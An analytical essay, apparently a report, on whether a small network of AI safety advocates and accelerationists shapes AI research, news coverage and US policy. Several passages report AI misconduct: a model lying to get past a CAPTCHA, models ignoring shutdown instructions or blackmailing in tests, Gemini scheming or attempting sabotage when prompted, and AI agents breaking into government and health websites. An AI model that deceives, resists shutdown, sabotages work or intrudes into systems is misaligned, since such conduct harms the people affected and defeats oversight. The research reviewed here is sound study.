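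Roytburg and Miller most likely put each mixed author on whichever side the score was closer to. If they had left mixed authors out, the answer should have been 100 percent. Every paper by a pure ethics author has an ethics keyword and no paper by a pure safety author does, so the two groups can't have written any of the 6,442 papers together. If mixed authors were assigned by score, chance would produce between 50 and 66 percent, depending on how many went to each side.

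The observed 83.1 percent is still well above that range, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 83.1 and 38 percent. Part of the remaining gap comes from the method. Authors get their labels from their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people more alike on this measure. The study tested its result by shuffling the labels at random, which doesn't correct for this.

Of the people who published more than once, 51 percent had used the vocabulary of both fields. This is weak evidence of real exchange, because one stray keyword is enough to count an author as mixed, and the keyword lists overlap, with "AI transparency" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list. Still, the figure fits badly with the idea that the two communities have no contact.

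Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their results are about authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-authorship paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the study gave authors random labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so the concentration has very little to do with safety and ethics. A few people co-author far more than everyone else, and most paths between any two groups will pass through them.

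In the study, two safety researchers could be linked within five steps of co-authorship in 23.6 percent of cases, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher in 16.9 percent, and two ethics researchers in only 15.0 percent. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from the safety researchers they are supposedly cut off from. This suggests that safety researchers are the more tightly connected group, as the critics say, but also that ethics researchers are scattered.

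The study has no category for accelerationists, so it doesn't measure their ties to safety researchers. Never working with Gebru's colleagues doesn't bring a safety researcher any closer to Andreessen. The findings suggest that safety researchers keep somewhat to themselves, which could be true even if the premise that they overlap with accelerationists is entirely false.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

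A closed group may also fool itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of research on "scheming", which means an AI system secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want it to have. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangers.

They compared the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which delighted the trainers who had raised her like a child. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its teachers. He found that the teachers had unknowingly prompted Nim, who mostly produced strings of signs until someone gave him food. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace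 published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has repeated several of these mistakes. It relies on striking anecdotes, such as the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get past a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for it. Many studies also lack a control condition. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down will sometimes carry on with the task, which sounds alarming, but nobody had checked whether a model would waver in the same way when given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. They also object to words like "pretending", which one paper used 137 times.

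Their explanation is partly social. They write that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a "tight-knit community" that expects AGI soon, which creates a constant risk of groupthink. They never count the authors, although this would have been easy, and they don't show that outsiders would have drawn milder conclusions from the same results. They don't claim that AI systems can't scheme, and they want better experiments because they think the danger may be real. They criticize the evidence available in mid-2025, before the current models existed.

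As far as the critics could see, none of the main papers they discussed had been through formal peer review. Safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a safety lab whose work the critique covers, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years anywhere else. By the time a paper appears, the model it tested may be obsolete. Reviewers in computer science are also overworked, and some have used ChatGPT to do their reviews. The rest of machine learning has largely stopped waiting for journals too.

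This is a good defence of publishing early, but it doesn't answer the complaint about controls. Running the dessert version of a shutdown test takes only days and needs no editor's approval. The better reply is that some research doesn't need a control. If a company says its model never blackmails anyone, one clear case of blackmail proves the company wrong, however contrived the situation. But that case can't show how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, and citing it as evidence of that is misleading.

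The forums partly substitute for reviewers. Transformer describes discussions on LessWrong and its stricter offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, as quick, detailed and fair-minded. But to join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of its existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual places. Some told him that they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which supports the criticism that the field is insular.

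Outside checks on alignment research seem to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read ten alignment papers and found none that mentioned an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed the risks that remained. Only one person judged the papers, and with so small a sample the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie didn't apply the same test to ordinary machine-learning papers, which might have done no better.

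Researchers in the field have also published reassuring results. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini models chances to misbehave during real coding work at the company. They found no scheming unless the prompts encouraged it, but the models sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when a prompt supplied a hidden goal or urged them to act independently. The chimpanzee paper had recommended this kind of comparison. Because Google has an interest in showing that its models behave well, the study is better evidence against groupthink among safety researchers than it is evidence that Gemini behaves well.

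### More applicants, the same doors

Many more people now want to work on AI safety. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, though until recently most academics thought it very fringe.

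As AI safety programmes become more popular, they attract people with different training and different friends, but popularity alone doesn't change who chooses among them. MATS now rejects nearly as large a share of its applicants as Harvard does, and it still depends on the same small circle of donors. A programme with twenty times as many applicants as before can use the larger pool to admit a wider range of people or to select those who already sound most like its staff.

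AI safety researchers disagree with each other more than the field's critics acknowledge. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, who were more divided than the interviewer had expected, even on standard views such as that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, maps about 115 organisations and 17 research directions. But the number of organisations is weak evidence of independence if many of them apply to the same foundation for funding. The field's links to universities may also be thin, since *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, finds that individual researchers with hybrid credentials connect academia and companies.

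Mainstream AI research is also narrow, and it did not need effective altruists to make it so. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that it became a monoculture of ever-larger deep learning models because the whole field judged progress by scores on shared tests.

The same preference for things that are easy to score may explain a gap in safety research. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why researchers on AI safety and ethics so rarely study people, for example by observing how users come to depend on a chatbot. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Respondents in every discipline valued such studies more than their own practice would suggest. Technical researchers valued them less than social scientists did, and collaborated least with other disciplines. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared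 only about better test scores and AGI, planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

Most respondents came from a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so they were probably unusually open-minded, and the real divide may be wider. One said that even there "the safety groups have money and presence". Still, respondents rated lack of time as the main thing that had stopped them from studying people, followed by lack of funding, with both well ahead of harm to their careers. One had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. At those prices, studies of people will stay rare unless a funder pays for them, and there are very few charities to ask.

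## How commentators steer the debate

Most people outside AI safety don't read its research papers. They learn the field's terms and concerns from columnists, podcasters and posts on X. If a few commentators supply those terms to everyone else, that supports the premise that a small circle controls the agenda, because it is hard to raise a question that the usual terms don't cover.

### How a label spreads

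On 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, TechCrunch published an article about e/acc, "doomers" and "decels" (people who want AI to slow down). *Views on AI aren't binary* lists it among press pieces from that year. Academics then took up the labels. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Gilardi and colleagues sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks.

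Once a label is common, people have to respond to it. Amodei spends part of his interviews denying that he is a doomer. A guest at a Senate forum who thinks "p(doom)" is a silly question must explain why before discussing anything else. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that such narratives also constrain what governments decide and do. But one of its three groups of storytellers is the scholars who say the most urgent harms are already here, so Gebru's side of the argument has also become a standard position.

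The labels have also spread further than the arguments behind them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared news coverage across world regions and found that societal risks got the most attention, while existential risks ranked near the bottom. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) compared Swedish opinion articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk, and articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term risks.

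### A map of 740 accounts

In 2025 a software entrepreneur who hoped to move into work with more social impact mapped the people who discuss AI on X. He picked about 50 accounts that he considered good on the subject, looked up whom they followed, and kept expanding the list in the same way. An account's authority score rose when other accounts with high scores followed it, which is roughly how Google first ranked web pages. An AI model checked that each person really did post about AI. It then summarised about 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts, and he used the summaries to sort the accounts into five outlooks:

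- The "pragmatic safety establishment" expects AGI within five to ten years and thinks that good institutions and testing can make it safe.
- The "high p(doom)ers" expect superintelligence to kill everyone and want an immediate international halt.
- The "frontier capability maximizers" want to keep scaling models up and to fix safety problems along the way.
- The "open source democratizers" think it too dangerous to leave AI to a few closed companies.
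- The "paradigm skeptics" doubt that today's methods lead to AGI and worry more about bias, labour exploitation and environmental damage.

The mapping method guarantees that chains of follows connect the accounts on the map, so a critic can't take those connections as evidence of a single network. Starting with 50 beekeepers would also produce a well-connected map of beekeepers. A writer whom nobody on the list followed could never have joined it, however many readers she had elsewhere.

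The mapmaker also removed everyone with more than 300,000 followers, because he thought they were too popular to reveal much about a niche. That rule excludes Musk, Altman and Andreessen, who are among the people critics most often have in mind. The map is therefore a poor guide to who reaches the public.

Following someone doesn't imply agreement, since many people follow their opponents to argue with them. A fairer test would use the same data to count how often accounts in one group follow accounts in another, and compare the result with what chance would produce. The five outlooks are weak evidence of variety, because clustering programs usually find clusters. Still, the sceptics who supposedly have no voice in the debate are among the accounts with the most authority on the map.

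### Investors' private chats

Some of the most influential conversations happen in private and never appear on X. *The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, described a network of private WhatsApp and Signal groups that formed around Andreessen. One correspondent had the impression that Andreessen spent half his life on a hundred chats at once. Sriram Krishnan, a technology consultant, started one of the groups in spring 2020 with a dozen prominent people from Silicon Valley. Within a year he had launched dozens more, including some about AI. The entrepreneur Erik Torenberg later set up Chatham House, a Signal group with 300 members.

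Krishnan called the chats "the memetic upstream of mainstream opinion", and by April 2025 he was the White House's senior policy adviser for AI. Smith interviewed about 20 participants and concluded that the chats were the most important place where Silicon Valley's alliance with Trump took shape. Thomas Chatterton Williams, a writer who had belonged to one of the chats, told Smith that an outsider would think everyone was reaching the same conclusions independently.

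Hardly anyone can check these claims, because the messages delete automatically and most members either had no screenshots or wouldn't share them. Participants also have reasons to exaggerate the chats' influence, since those who like the result want credit for it and those who left in disgust want to believe they escaped something powerful. Silicon Valley investors also had ordinary reasons to back Trump, such as taxes and cryptocurrency rules.

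The report also contains very little about AI. The group members it describes argue about China, school curricula, tariffs and San Francisco's district attorney. It shows that a future White House adviser on AI spent years organising conversations among investors. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what he learned there about AI or whether he acted on it. None of the members named in the report is a leading safety advocate, so it doesn't support the premise that the two camps overlap.

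One episode does fit what critics expect of rivals who share a network. Joe Lonsdale and Balaji Srinivasan quarrelled fiercely about China in Chatham House. When Smith asked about it, both quickly posted on X that the disagreement was friendly, and Lonsdale wrote that they would always be on the same side against "communists and lefty journalists". But both men are investors, and even among investors the solidarity had limits. That same month Sacks declared the group "worthless" because its loudest voices disliked Trump, and three members soon left.

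### A scenario and two open letters

The safety camp's best-documented success with a powerful reader is "AI 2027", a story about the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with several colleagues in April 2025. In the story, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research, and a race with China discourages caution. The AI kills everyone in one of the two endings. The team's summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the scenario as a best guess based on trends, war games and expert advice.

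Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that very few people were thinking about superintelligence through concrete stories. The scarcity of such stories probably helped his spread, since a story with dates is much easier to retell than a table of probabilities. He also had a forecasting record. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, called his 2021 forecast of AI in 2026 "shockingly accurate", but added that the new work could equally be read as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI companies' own culture.

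The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo, and Vice President J. D. Vance then told Douthat that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

An essay by Kokotajlo and a few colleagues helped put the question of a pause to Vice President J. D. Vance, but it didn't determine his answer. The essay presented the race with China as a cause of the disaster it described, while Vance treated the race as a reason to keep going. The administration spent much of the following year trying to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2026, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* said it was still unclear how his views on AI and work might become policy.

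The effect of open letters is easier to see in newspaper coverage. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis analysed 13,795 articles from nine French papers between 2012 and mid-2022. The risks of AI became a distinct subject in 2015, after well-known people including Stephen Hawking and Musk signed a letter about autonomous weapons. But coverage peaked in 2018, when President Macron announced a national AI strategy. From 2016 to 2019, about 23 percent of the coverage concerned official announcements, conferences and support for start-ups. The government and the big technology companies soon drew more attention to their own plans than the signatories had drawn to the risks.

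The 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models only briefly changed whom German newspapers quoted. Lüders, Promies and colleagues found in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* that the newspapers had until then mostly quoted people who used chatbots or suffered from them. In April 2023, just after the letter, the newspapers turned to developers and to people who could judge the ethics of the technology.

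### Whom reporters quote

Lüders and colleagues also identified 1,247 people whom ten German newspapers quoted about ChatGPT and similar tools in 689 articles between November 2022 and April 2024. Of these people, 30 percent came from business, 30 percent from science and 12 percent from politics. This is evidence against the common complaint that industry dominates the news about AI.

Other counts of news sources support the complaint. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 British study in which industry supplied 33 percent of sources, almost twice as many as universities. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 percent of the people quoted in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology, while only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came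 from civil society groups. But Barakat defined AI news broadly enough to include a story about X suing a group that studies hate speech, and a definition that broad will bring in more people from technology companies.

The newest figures come from Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, a report by CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations departments. It covers 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 countries and territories between January and June 2026. Chief executives made up 30 percent of the leading commentators and other senior executives 25 percent, so business had 55 percent altogether. Regulators had 22 percent and academics 14. Charities and think tanks had 3 percent, and unions 1. (The report's summary gives chief executives "almost half", which doesn't match its own chart.)

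These shares measure industry's influence better than the small circle's. The executives in CARMA's report seem to include the heads of banks and retailers, who have nothing to do with either camp. Bengio would count as an academic in any of these studies, though he is one of the safety camp's most prominent members.

The figures for individuals are also easy to misread. Sanchis gives Musk 30 percent of the "leading voices", Altman 28 and Amodei 17, but these are shares of the total for just ten chief executives. Musk and Altman together made up about 5 percent of everyone quoted in the German sample.

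Amodei had only 4 percent in 2025, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Sanchis attributes his rise to Anthropic's public clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls. Amodei had talked about safety for years, but the fight with the Pentagon drew the attention of far more reporters.

Executives do most of the talking in AI coverage, but they can't dictate its tone. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype?* that three leading American newspapers were mostly cautious about AI, though articles were more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own tools. In CARMA's data, negative coverage rose from 13 percent in 2025 to 28 percent in the first half of 2026, while positive coverage fell from 57 to 47 percent.

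The quarrel between the two camps cannot explain why newspapers neglect ethics either. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found that Swiss, German, British and American newspapers already gave little space to moral questions between November 2020 and November 2022. Its sample ended two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly any newspaper readers had heard of e/acc.

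### Subjects that came from outside

Data centres are the clearest counterexample to the claim that a small circle decides which questions people ask about AI, because they drew wide attention even though that circle had no wish to discuss them. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reported in 2026 that more than seven in ten Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, up from just over four in ten the previous autumn. Spotlight PA (2026) counted more than 800 groups in 49 states fighting some 1,500 planned sites, and described the opposition as many separate local disputes that only look like one movement from a distance.

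These groups have also had more practical effect than the famous signatories of the 2023 request to pause training, which the leading companies ignored. According to Fortune (2026), public opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

The circle may still have contributed to the anger. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll in which only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data centre near their home, so most of them were not reacting to noise or to a building they could see. The Week's *The data center backlash* treats opposition to the buildings as an expression of wider anger at AI, which industry leaders themselves have said could cause mass unemployment or extinction. If that is right, the commentators helped to create the anger but did not direct it at data centres.

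Parents did more than either camp to make children's use of chatbots a public issue. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm children's safety online was 50 percentage points higher than the share who expected it to help. Artists also raised their own concerns. Illustrators sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, and Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after striking for almost five months.

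Critics can reply that these subjects needed a building site, a death or a strike to get news coverage, while the risk of extinction got it through essays and famous signatures. This inequality means that harms without a dramatic event, such as a biased decision about someone's benefits, may still go unnoticed. In CARMA's count, bias made up only 3 percent of objections to AI and copyright 4 percent.

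Warnings about job losses come from inside the AI industry as well as outside it. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Job losses made up 13 percent of the objections that CARMA counted, more than any other specific complaint, yet only 1 percent of the leading commentators came from unions. Newspaper readers therefore hear a lot about AI and layoffs, but mostly from executives, who tend to talk about retraining and productivity.

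## Who gets heard in government

Executives who dominate news coverage of AI don't necessarily get their way in government. By Robert Dahl's test, the premise that a small circle is in control holds only if the network of accelerationists and safety advocates regularly gets its way against other groups. American politicians have made many decisions about AI since 2024, but most can't be used for this test because the two camps were on opposing sides.

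### Decisions that one camp was bound to win

California's SB 1047 is a typical case. The bill would have required developers to test the largest models for catastrophic dangers and let the state sue violators. Safety groups sponsored it, and OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, which was a win for the accelerationists. Signing it would have been a win for the safety advocates, so a critic who counts both camps as one network could have treated either outcome as a victory for that network.

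| Decision | Accelerationists wanted | Safety advocates wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | A veto | The governor's signature | Vetoed |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, US Senate, July 2025 | A moratorium | No moratorium | Rejected, 99 to 1 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | No state law | The governor's signature | Signed |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | A veto | The version the legislature had passed | Signed after the governor softened it |
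| Federal moves against state laws, late 2025 to mid-2026 | One national rulebook that overrides the states | State laws kept, at least until Congress passes strong rules | An executive order, but no act of Congress |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No binding rules | Binding rules | Voluntary promises |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are milder than SB 1047. Both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to the news site NOTUS, attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. Trump's executive order that December told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them. The White House (2026) later proposed a national policy framework, which was still a proposal in July.

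Even if one camp or the other had won each of the six decisions, that would not be evidence that the two camps together hold power, because the same would be true if coin tosses had settled them. Either camp alone would have had only a one in 64 chance of winning all six that way. The actual results were mixed. Accelerationists got the veto and most of what they wanted from the accord, safety advocates got the Senate vote and SB 53, and neither side got everything it wanted in the other two decisions.

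Even a camp's clear wins may owe little to its efforts. In a 1980 essay on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, the political theorist Brian Barry used "lucky" to describe people who get what they want because others happen to want it too. Safety advocates were lucky in July 2025, when Steve Bannon's populists and Elizabeth Warren's Democrats opposed the moratorium for their own reasons. Accelerationists have been lucky since Trump returned to office, because a president who wants American dominance and a rising stock market would probably have resisted AI rules even without their advice.

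A better test is a decision on which both camps agreed against outsiders, and September and October 2026 produced several that come close.

### A slowdown, a threat and a lunch

In September 2026 some of the most powerful people in AI supported slowing its development. Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed the call, according to *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026). News of AI agents breaking into outside systems made the idea more urgent. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

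No company wants to slow down alone, so a slowdown needs an agreement among rivals. Competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law, whatever their motives. According to Austin, the companies called this legal risk the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down.

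This fits poorly with the control premise. Four company heads who rarely agree had said roughly the same thing, and the president replied by threatening prosecution. Critics can answer that accelerationists such as David Sacks were happy with the outcome, which is probably true, but that makes the episode another fight between the camps. Some of the company heads may also not have been very serious, since a chief executive who says he would slow down if the law allowed it gets credit for caution without losing sales.

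Even after the threat, Amodei had access to political leaders that very few people with an idea for a bill have. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with Trump on Sunday 27 September and the next day took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to John Thune, the Senate majority leader.

On the Tuesday some 20 executives and investors came to the White House for lunch. Trump and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, and asks each company that trains frontier models for four layers of control:

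- internal controls that monitor what a model can do during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though it says that turning these steps into law may make sense one day. Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. No public authority receives the auditors' findings. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the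 agreement but did not say what they would be.

Johnson and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, were also at the White House that day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir came to the lunch. None of the guests Görgen lists represented workers, consumers or state governments. None came from the safety camp's non-profits either, so Amodei was the closest to a safety advocate at the lunch. Görgen, who follows the subject from Brazil's perspective, objects most to the absence of other countries, because the companies' agents had broken into Australia's public health portal as well as American sites.

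The two camps read the accord differently. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters that it was only "a start" and Sacks declaring on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Outsiders were less happy. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm. Chen adds that 26 state attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency.

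Of all the decisions since 2024, this one best supports the critics. Six companies that disagree about nearly everything signed the same document, and elected officials who wanted binding rules got none. But the evidence is mixed, because Amodei had asked for a law the day before and got only a promise. The companies also had little persuading to do, because the administration already preferred working with them to regulating them, a preference that Vice President Vance praised that same day, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In Basu's account, Trump even pressed the companies into the pact, to show that an industry split over safety could still govern itself.

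On the day of the lunch, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Safety advocates have used the term for decades to mean a machine far more capable than people, which might escape their control. As Görgen points out, Trump's order defines it exactly as the law already defined ordinary AI and doesn't mention risk. The official use of the term has therefore not advanced the safety advocates' argument.

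### An inquiry, a task force and a private regulator

The morning after the lunch, Ferguson revealed that the FTC had opened an inquiry weeks earlier into the harm AI might do to consumers, covering several of the companies that had just signed. A few days later, Trump appointed him to a new task force that will manage the government's relations with the same companies.

Austin thinks this is deliberate. Under the accord, the companies may meet and agree on standards, which looks like permission to ignore antitrust law. But that permission is only a president's word, and the FTC can withdraw it whenever the companies coordinate on something the administration dislikes, such as going slower. The permission is even weaker than Austin suggests, because states and private parties can also bring antitrust cases, and the accord binds neither. Whether or not anyone planned the sequence, companies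 in this position have to consider what the White House wants, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they run AI policy.

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Ferguson among the other members, along with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The members report to Trump and his chief of staff.

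Trump said that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies, which is a wider range than the lunch list. These groups can only be consulted, because every member of the task force is an administration official. Membership will matter little if the task force has no powers, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump hasn't said what powers it will have.

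Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own regulator, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would coordinate tests of models before release and decide how companies should report incidents. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to do this without the government.

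They say their model is FINRA, the private, broker-funded organisation through which American stockbrokers police each other. But the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments, while SAFA would have nobody above it. Görgen gives a good reason to worry about that, because OpenAI failed to follow its own proposed rules for reporting incidents. It learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the Australian health portal, and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Days later, it left the case off a list of incidents that it published alongside the proposal.

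SAFA would be a better test of the control premise than any row in the table, because companies on both sides of the risk debate want it and would write its rules without outsiders. But it doesn't exist yet, and it isn't clear whether the accord replaces it.

An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework that gives the US government early access to frontier models for review, but the framework is confidential. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Their request, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), appeared on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Outsiders can't object to terms they can't read, so the secrecy is a plain case of agenda-setting. The complaint came from people close to the safety camp, which suggests that they don't see themselves as insiders on this issue.

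### What the campaign money bought

A super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife Anna are also large donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

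How much the two networks have raised is unclear. Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but in July Citation Needed's tracker showed only $75.8 million in its three super PACs. Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the other network, claimed to have raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), but its three super PACs had reported raising only $9.2 million. Some of the rest is presumably in both networks' non-profits, which don't have to name their donors.

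Neither network has been very open about its money. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Anthropic barred Public First's non-profit from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections. This restriction has less effect than it seems to, because the non-profit can use those gifts to pay expenses such as rent, leaving more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

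By July, the rivals Leading the Future and Public First had spent similar sums on candidates, $24.7 million and $20.8 million respectively. By the end of the election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Anthropic takes in more than that in half a day, so a lack of money did not limit their spending.

Leading the Future and Public First spent much of their primary money on one Democratic race in New York City, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything the two networks spent in the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI rules and had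 campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

It also seems to have scared the AI super PACs away from close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the industry had noticed how much voters disliked it. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

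A super PAC can achieve a high success rate by spending on safe seats, so any measure of its power should exclude races its candidates were already favoured to win. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) challenged Fairshake's claim to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent, by separating safe races from competitive ones. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, which is little better than chance.

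The groups' money may have had an effect even in elections they lost. White thinks much of their power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. If a member drops a bill because $8 million might go to supporting her next opponent, that doesn't appear in any vote count, and Bachrach and Baratz thought Dahl's method would miss this kind of influence. The midterms probably made legislators less afraid. The two networks also spent against each other in the midterms, in a contest over the content of the first national AI law, as CNBC (2026) described in July, which a single network would be unlikely to do.

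The Brockmans gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Brockman attended the White House lunch the next year. Amodei did too, although he had given $1 million to the other side's network and Trump's supporters treat him as a villain. An invitation therefore can't have depended on donating to Trump's side, and running a frontier company was enough to get one.

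### Officials from venture capital, fellows from foundations

Andreessen Horowitz can lobby people it already knows in the Trump administration. Kupor was the firm's first employee and later its managing partner, before Trump picked him to run the Office of Personnel Management. Sriram Krishnan, who started the investors' group chats, was a partner there until he joined the White House. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. Vance worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel spent about $15 million supporting his 2022 Senate campaign.

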